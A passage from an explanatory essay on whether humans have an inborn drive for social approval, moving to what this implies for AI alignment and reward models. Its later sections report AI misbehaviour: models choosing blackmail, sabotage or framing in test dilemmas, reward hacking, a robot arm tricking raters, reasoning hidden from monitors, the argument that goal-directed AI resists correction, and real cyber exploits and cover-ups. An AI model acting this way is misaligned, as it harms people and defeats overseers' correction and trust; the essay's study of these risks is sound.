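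Touch satisfies this need. Mice that could hear and smell their siblings through a perforated divider were as eager for contact after three days as mice kept alone. Running through a tunnel lined with soft cloth reduced the need and inhibited more than 90% of the 15 isolation neurons recorded. Cloth can therefore partly substitute for a companion, which is the sort of mistake one would expect from a crude inborn detector.

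The finding supports the general idea that the genome can specify a social drive through a simple cue. But this drive is for company, which Byrnes assigns to a different circuit from approval. The neurons don't fit his person signal either, though he had guessed it might come from the same part of the hypothalamus, because they responded specifically to isolation and reunion. Meeting a strange female or a pup didn't have the same effect.

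Research on rank in animals is mostly about dominance. Nelson, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Molecular and neural control of social hierarchy by forebrain-thalamocortical circuit*, put unfamiliar male mice in groups of three or four through about a week of territorial encounters. About a week of contests followed, in which two mice met head-on in a tube and the first to leave lost, and stable rankings emerged. Of 25 brain regions examined, five differed in activity between the highest- and lowest-ranked mice. Part of the hypothalamus was more active in the highest-ranked mice, as was the mediodorsal thalamus, which connects with the frontal cortex. Destroying the mediodorsal thalamus before the mice had met made their rankings less stable, but destroying it afterwards did not. Activating it temporarily made the lowest-ranked mice win more often.

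*Mesocorticolimbic circuit mechanisms of social dominance behavior*, a 2024 review, describes similar effects in the cortex. Strengthening certain connections there raised a mouse's rank, and weakening them lowered it. Byrnes assigns both the thalamus and the cortex to the learning subsystem, so these results don't locate an inborn drive for rank. They also concern how mice win, not whether they want to. *An appetite for aggressive behavior*, a 2023 rat study, comes closer to showing whether animals want to win. It found that both male and female rats find winning a fight rewarding, and that seeking out such fights depends on dopamine.

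### Is the desire recent?

Sutskever supposed that evolution built in concern for social standing recently, but this looks wrong for dominance. Zebrafish form stable dominance relationships (Heagy, Clements and colleagues, 2024, *Socially induced plasticity of the posterior tuberculum and motor behavior in zebrafish*). Zebrafish also have a pathway called the winner's circuit, which starts in the habenula, a small structure deep in the brain. Strengthening this pathway helps a fish win, and weakening it leads the fish to surrender.

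In *Virtual social interaction reveals that the dorsal habenula-IPN pathway is essential* (2026), Islam, Torigoe and colleagues held pairs of male zebrafish in place and let each fight an image of the other in virtual reality. Fish with a silenced winner's circuit were worse at attacking and at keeping their opponent in front of them. The fish were fighting partly to escape mild electric shocks, so the experiment tested their skill more than any wish for rank. But the paper cites a recent mouse study in which a corresponding pathway affected who won dominance contests. If fish and mice inherited this pathway from a common ancestor, it is hundreds of millions of years old.

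Some fish also seem to respond to the prospect of a higher rank. *Role of Habenula in Social and Reproductive Behaviors in Fish*, a 2022 review, reports that in the social brain regions of the cichlid *A. burtoni*, genes that mark neural activity are more active in males that see an opportunity to rise than in males whose rank is settled, whether high or low.

None of these animals has shown that it wants to be admired, so Sutskever could still be right about prestige. But other animals may have precursors of that desire. Byrnes cites experiments in which rats freed trapped companions, but only those they were friendly towards. He thinks rodents might have the compassion half of his circuit, though he allows that a rat might just find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. Matthew Gervais, a psychologist at Brunel University, suggests in *Sentiments, Respect, and the Evolution of Norm Psychology*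 that human respect grew out of other primates' attraction to tolerant dominant animals. If either is right, the desire for admiration could have evolved through changes to existing circuits, which would take less time than evolving new ones.

### Is it nearly universal?

Sutskever also said that the desire is very reliable, even in people with unusual mental conditions. Byrnes's account predicts exceptions. He suspects that psychopathy (he calls it "sociopathy") comes from unusually low arousal. Because arousal multiplies the other terms, sympathy and approval would both be weak, while drives such as hunger would stay at normal strength. In the calculation above, cutting arousal from 0.8 to 0.1 reduces the reward for pleasing a boss from 0.4 to 0.05.

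Other theories explain psychopathy just as easily. Gervais treats it as a lasting absence of respect for other people. Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, cites evidence that psychopaths have trouble with learning in general, so they might not learn to value approval. These theories explain antisocial behaviour, and none is based on measurements of how much psychopaths want to be admired.

Byrnes's view of autism is more tentative. He thinks many autistic people care less than usual about approval but have fairly typical levels of compassion. In his account, they avoid eye contact and direct attention because they find them overwhelming. The circuit would then fire mostly when the other person is thinking about something else, which would strengthen compassion and leave the desire for approval weak.

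One reader who described herself as autistic told Byrnes that she had the opposite pattern, with almost no empathic concern but a very strong drive to be liked. Byrnes speculated that an unusually strong reaction to attention can make some people crave approval and others avoid attention when the reaction becomes unbearable. That may be true, but it lets the theory explain either result after the fact. A better test is his prediction that people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, will tend to care more about status relative to compassion, which he hasn't checked.

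So the premise may hold for most people, but the strength of the desire seems to vary a good deal. Inborn drives can differ in strength too, so this variation isn't evidence against one.

### Can approval explain punishment?

People follow their group's norms and also punish others for breaking them. Byrnes attributes much of this punishment to approval reward as well. If your friends admire honesty, criticising a liar shows them that you value it too.

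A reader objected that this works only if people already understand punishment as a sign of what someone values. In a group where nobody had ever punished anyone, criticising a liar would win you no approval, so nobody would start doing it. Sympathy for victims could explain why people punish harmful acts, but people also punish harmless ones, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

Byrnes replied with a model in two steps. First, conflicts arise for reasons that have nothing to do with approval. Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth's lobbying makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice starts to see her as an enemy and gets angry. Second, everyone learns from such conflicts that people get angry about things they dislike, so they can use anger to show what they value. If Carol admires Doris, and Doris loves baggy jeans, Carol can win her approval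 by mocking someone in skinny jeans.

The reader found this plausible but asked how the friend-or-enemy setting changes. Byrnes admitted he hadn't worked that out in detail, so his reply depends on the part of the circuit that nobody has found.

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), Heyes offers another way for punishment to start. People and other animals tend to like what is familiar and dislike surprises, so a child who sees someone behave oddly feels uncomfortable and becomes less friendly. That discourages the behaviour even if the child doesn't intend to punish anyone. This explanation would cover harmless violations, and Byrnes could adopt it as his first step.

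People may also punish others less often than laboratory studies suggest. In economic games, people will pay to punish someone who has cheated a stranger. Heyes reports that Western adults rarely do anything similar in everyday settings when nobody is watching, and she suspects that players in the laboratory punish partly to win the experimenters' approval.

### The case that people learn it

Heyes's broader theory is a rival to Byrnes's. It is about norms but also covers why people seek approval. She thinks humans inherit only small changes to abilities that other animals have, including a tendency to attend to faces and voices, greater sensitivity to social rewards, and better general learning. Cannell similarly thinks that children learn to want status.

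In Heyes's account, a toddler learns to give because it gets her a hug, just as she learns to reach because it gets her a toy. With enough repetition, the action becomes rewarding in itself. A Victorian child who earned smiles by standing up when adults entered the room would come to enjoy standing up whether or not anyone smiled. Even an apparent instinct to copy prestigious people may begin, in young children, as a tendency to notice whoever is biggest or loudest.

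Heyes cites brain-imaging studies in which adults rated faces or music and then learned whether other people agreed. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, as food and money do. She takes this as evidence that people learn norms through general-purpose mechanisms. But Byrnes would expect the same result, because in his account an inborn drive works by sending signals to the reward system.

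The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks Heyes leaves something out. In *Affect Is at the Heart of Norm Psychology* (2023), Birch imagines talking to a colleague who doesn't know that she is about to lose her job. He has decided not to tell her and expects only discomfort if he does, but he feels growing pressure to be honest. He argues that neither simple reward learning nor a liking for predictability can explain this pressure. Approval reward might explain it, if imagining how others would judge his silence is itself unpleasant. Birch instead suggests that the emotional system constantly and unconsciously simulates the consequences of possible actions.

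Byrnes doubts that the desire for approval is purely learned, mainly because learned desires fade when they stop predicting reward. If people wanted approval only because it brought food and help, they should stop caring about the opinions of those who can give them neither. Heyes would answer that approval has become rewarding through long association with those benefits, but she doesn't say how long it should stay rewarding once they stop.

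The two theories overlap, because Heyes also thinks people inherit a sensitivity to social rewards. If a baby is born liking hugs and smiles, then the genome already makes some signs of approval rewarding. On her view, though, the genome doesn't have to do much more than that, which would solve most of Sutskever's puzzle, because the senses can detect a hug.

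## What the puzzle implies for giving values to AI

Sutskever raised his question during a conversation about alignment, but he didn't claim that answering it would align an AI. Patel saw human emotions as a possible alignment success, while Sutskever only called the puzzle an interesting mystery. He doesn't seem to have discussed it in public since. In August 2026 Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, reported that Safe Superintelligence was about to launch its first language model and that Sutskever was keeping silent.

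Other remarks in the November 2025 interview suggest why he might care about the answer. He thinks the emotions he connects with the human value function might be simple enough for researchers to map out. He argued that complex mechanisms can be very useful, but simple ones are useful in a much wider range of situations, which could be why emotions still serve people well in a world so unlike the one they evolved in. He gave hunger as an example of a feeling that now misleads people, because food is abundant. He thought an AI might pick up something equivalent to emotions from its training text, but he wasn't sure.

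Sutskever also thinks companies should aim to build AI that cares about sentient life. He said this might be easier than building AI that cares only about humans, because the AI would be sentient too. People feel some empathy for animals, and he suspects this is because the brain models others with the same circuit it uses to model itself, since that is most efficient. Patel objected that most sentient beings might eventually be AIs, so an AI that cares about sentient life wouldn't necessarily leave humans in control. Sutskever accepted that it might not be the best criterion, and added that it would help if someone could cap the power of the strongest systems.

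Byrnes's account gives a reason to doubt that shared circuits are enough to make an AI care about people. In his account, you also use the same concept of stress for yourself and your boss, but whether you mind her stress depends on the separate friend-or-enemy setting. An AI could likewise model people with the same machinery it uses to model itself and still not care what happens to them.

Sutskever's most direct comment on alignment was about generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. He said that an AI's ability to learn human values and its ability to pursue them are both fragile. He asked whether both might be cases of unreliable generalisation, which he considers the most fundamental weakness of current models. He didn't say how much improving generalisation would help, and called such questions unanswerable for now.

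If he is right, solving the puzzle would be less useful on its own. In Byrnes's account, the genome supplies crude cues, and learning extends them to things like podcasts and job titles. An AI that had the same cues but generalised badly might care about approval in the situations it was trained on and behave unpredictably elsewhere.

### Did evolution succeed with status?

Alignment researchers often compare evolution to a training process that selected for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, directly or through relatives. By that standard, the training failed, because people want sex more than they want copies of their genes, and contraception lets them have sex without passing on their genes.

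Eli Tyre offers status as a counterexample in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*. The markers of high status vary enormously between cultures and keep changing. Yet people learn to recognise them, and some plan for decades to get them, in careers that didn't exist when the brain evolved. Tyre contrasts this with sexual attraction. Learning that a woman is infertile doesn't make her less attractive to heterosexual men, which suggests that evolution gave men preferences for visible signs of fertility. Tyre couldn't list similar signs for status, which people seek even on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face.

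Several readers replied that evolution was never aiming at status. Any process that produces an agent with stable goals will look successful if you decide afterwards that those goals were the target. If a company tried to make an AI helpful and it instead developed a stable goal of making paperclips, the company would have failed. Developers need to choose a goal first and then instil it, and the human desire for status doesn't show that anyone can do this.

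Tyre agreed that an AI reliably aligned with the wrong thing would be a failure. He later called his post badly written and restated it as a narrower claim. He had once believed that evolution couldn't possibly have made people want genetic fitness, because they had no such concept and evolution could only create desires for things close to the senses. The human desire for status suggests that this explanation is wrong or incomplete, since status is an abstract concept that people have to learn. He added that this doesn't mean evolution aligned humans, or that alignment is easy.

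The objection doesn't affect the narrower claim, which is about what kinds of goal are possible, no matter who chose them. But that claim depends on the assumption that people have a single goal called status, which Byrnes doubts. At lunch, Bob might want to sit at the cool kids' table, and at dinner he might dream of being a film star, without having any concept that connects the two. An inborn circuit could make each prospect attractive when he thinks of it. Tyre thought a shared concept was more likely, because people so consistently pursue prestige in its many forms.

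In response to the restatement, Byrnes also suggested that people may have defined "status" after the fact, as whatever the approval drive makes them want. If so, there may be no clear answer to whether the drive matches status exactly. Tyre had raised a similar worry in a footnote to his original post. New technology could still separate the drive from status. Byrnes mentioned that everyone might become addicted to flattering digital friends. Such people might feel liked all day while their standing among other humans fell.

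He thinks the mechanism works only for certain social goals. It can produce a desire for approval because people use the same concept of happiness for themselves and for others. Genetic fitness has no similar link to anything a person feels. Many goals that developers want to give an AI, such as accepting correction from its operators, may also lack such a link.

### Writing a reward function for a brain-like AI

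Byrnes studies social drives partly because he hopes to use them in AI. He expects the most powerful future systems to be "brain-like", meaning that they will learn a world model and use it to pursue reward. Someone will therefore have to write their reward functions. He wants to understand how human social drives work, then ask whether developers can and should give such systems approval reward and the related reward for other people's happiness.

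Reward functions in current reinforcement learning nearly always score a system's outward behaviour and its results. Byrnes expects that if you secretly reward a robot whenever you notice it following the rules, it will learn to want you to notice, and will deceive you when that works better. Approval reward affects people differently because a thought alone can trigger it, so you can feel ashamed of a plan that nobody else knows about.

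That makes approval reward look useful for AI, but Byrnes has strong concerns that it won't work in a system at least as capable as a human. He can't prove that it won't. Nobody knows the details of the human version. An AI also wouldn't have a human body or grow up at human speed in a human society, so it might learn something else from the same circuit. Companies might also leave the drive out for competitive reasons.

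One reader pointed out that people mostly have to earn approval, because they can't edit their own minds and find it hard to fool everyone else. An advanced AI might be able to alter itself or deceive the people judging it. The reader gave the example of a robot arm that had learned to trick its human raters. Byrnes said his concerns overlap with these. He also said that approval reward makes people want to impress someone in the future, as well as feel proud of what they are doing now. An AI with a goal about the future has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, even if the goal is to be admired.

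### Why human intuitions about AI may mislead

Some researchers expect powerful AI to pursue its goals ruthlessly. Others find this bizarre, since neither people nor current language models usually behave that way. Byrnes, who is in the first group, thinks approval reward explains much of the disagreement. He argues that many human intuitions about what an intelligent agent would naturally do depend on having this drive.

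People usually think it normal for their goals to change over the years. But an agent that wants only to cure cancer has a reason to keep that goal, because it is less likely to find a cure if it stops wanting one. Byrnes thinks people are different because they judge their own desires mainly by imagining what their friends and idols would think of those desires. If their friends and idols would admire someone whose goals change, people are under no pressure to keep theirs the same.

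Byrnes explains long-term planning in a similar way. An 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class because she wants to be a doctor may have to wait 15 years for the result, so something has to motivate her today. He thinks it is nearly always the pleasure of doing something others would admire. He also thinks institutions work because about 99% of people want to follow norms and will help enforce them. A society of AIs without that desire would need rules that hold even when the enforcers would gain by breaking them, and he says no human society has ever had such rules.

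The 99% is a rough guess. One reader complained that Byrnes uses approval to explain even saving up for a car, and that a concept this flexible could explain almost anything. The complaint is fair, especially since nobody has found the circuit. But Byrnes's warning about AI assumes only that people have some inborn concern for what others think, and that an AI won't have that concern unless its design or training supplies it.

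Language models complicate the second premise, because they learn from human writing. Byrnes accepts that they show some of the behaviour he attributes to approval reward. He takes no position on whether that behaviour would last as they become more powerful, because he doesn't expect language models to reach human-level general intelligence.

Others expect rapid progress from the current approach. In an interview summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and pioneered training AI on human feedback, sees a one in three chance that, on the current trajectory, an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. If that risk is real, the question Byrnes sets aside is urgent.

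### Trained predictors and reward models

Developers already use something that resembles Byrnes's trained predictors. They can't write a rule that recognises a helpful answer, so they ask people to compare two answers to the same request. A network called a reward model learns from these judgements to give higher scores to answers people would prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback.

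A common formula turns the scores into the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that the person chooses A is 50%. If A leads by two points, it is about 88%. If the person chooses B anyway, training lowers A's score and raises B's. A trained predictor changes in much the same way when it predicts a reaction that doesn't happen.

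Neither method requires anyone to locate a concept in the network. Turner's engineer couldn't write code to read an AI's concept of a tree, but she could label examples and let learning find whatever internal features predict the labels. Developers can therefore attach reward to learned concepts without solving the location problem that troubled Sutskever, though they still can't be sure which concepts they have attached it to.

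The brain's predictors and an AI's reward model get their labels from different sources. In Byrnes's account, an inborn reaction labels a predictor's examples automatically, and for most predictors this continues throughout life. If you expect a warm welcome from someone who always turns away, the feeling you expected doesn't arrive, and the prediction should weaken. A reward model gets its labels from people, who can reward only what looks good to them. Once the developers stop collecting judgements, nothing corrects the model's mistakes, and its score serves as the reward even when it is wrong.

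What a system learns from its labels also depends on the concepts it already has. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained language models on synthetic documents about how they were meant to behave, before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which documents they had seen. The experiment didn't test reward models, but they also learn from examples, so the same examples can probably teach two reward models different values.

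Even rare errors in a reward model can do a lot of damage, because training searches for high scores. Suppose the model wildly overrates one answer in 1,000. A person who samples a single answer will almost never encounter the error. But if training tries 1,000 answers and reinforces the one with the highest score, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them is overrated. With 5,000 tries, the chance is over 99%. Researchers call exploiting such errors reward hacking.

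People exploit their own reward functions as well, and Sutskever named addiction as an exception to his claim that the human value function is very robust. But a person can try only a limited number of things in a lifetime. According to Patel, Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't give any single current approach more than a 50% chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

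The analogy with the brain also fails because the two systems came about differently. Engineers can look inside a network, identify a fault and train it again. Evolution could do none of that, but it tested inborn circuits over many generations, in whole lives rather than in artificial exercises. A developer with a new system has far less time to discover what it does in unusual circumstances.

Automated research could make up some of the difference. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them in training runs of about 30 minutes each on one chip. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight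 hours each. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, to long conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. But this approach only works on failures that researchers already know how to measure.

Inspection may also become harder, because developers will catch fewer problems by reading what models write if the models do more of their thinking internally. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on ways to monitor a network's internal activity directly.

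### Do trained values carry over to new situations?

Experiments can test Sutskever's suspicion that alignment is partly a problem of generalisation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's older model Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in fictional ethical dilemmas. The tests gave the model a goal it could achieve by committing blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It took the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

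The team mainly blames the model's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat, whereas the tests required the model to use tools and act on its own. Without relevant training, it seems to have fallen back on the way AIs behave in stories. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The researchers tried several sets of training examples. They measured the size of each in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

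| Training examples | Approximate size | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| The AI resists similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The AI resists and discusses its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The team got the 15% result by using another language model to select examples of good behaviour. Selecting them with the reward model from Claude's training worked even less well. The team thinks this reward model was bad at assessing what the AI should do in such situations. One would expect this kind of error when a learned detector is applied to cases unlike its training examples.

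The advice examples are the best evidence that values can carry over. In these conversations, the user makes the decision and the AI only discusses it, yet training on them changed what the AI did when it had to decide for itself. The quality of the reasoning mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and when the researchers skipped this step, the rate of unethical choices rose to 19%.

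Another experiment trained on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. A large set of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Good results on a test can be misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, and it almost never chose blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which hadn't trained on those dilemmas. In the experiments, training on the advice examples also led to a better score on a broader automated audit than training on the test-like examples, even with much less data.

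In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. The earlier experiments involved older models and mostly fictional tests, so these observations don't contradict them. But they make it hard to assume that a method which worked there will keep working as models become more capable and act more often in the real world.
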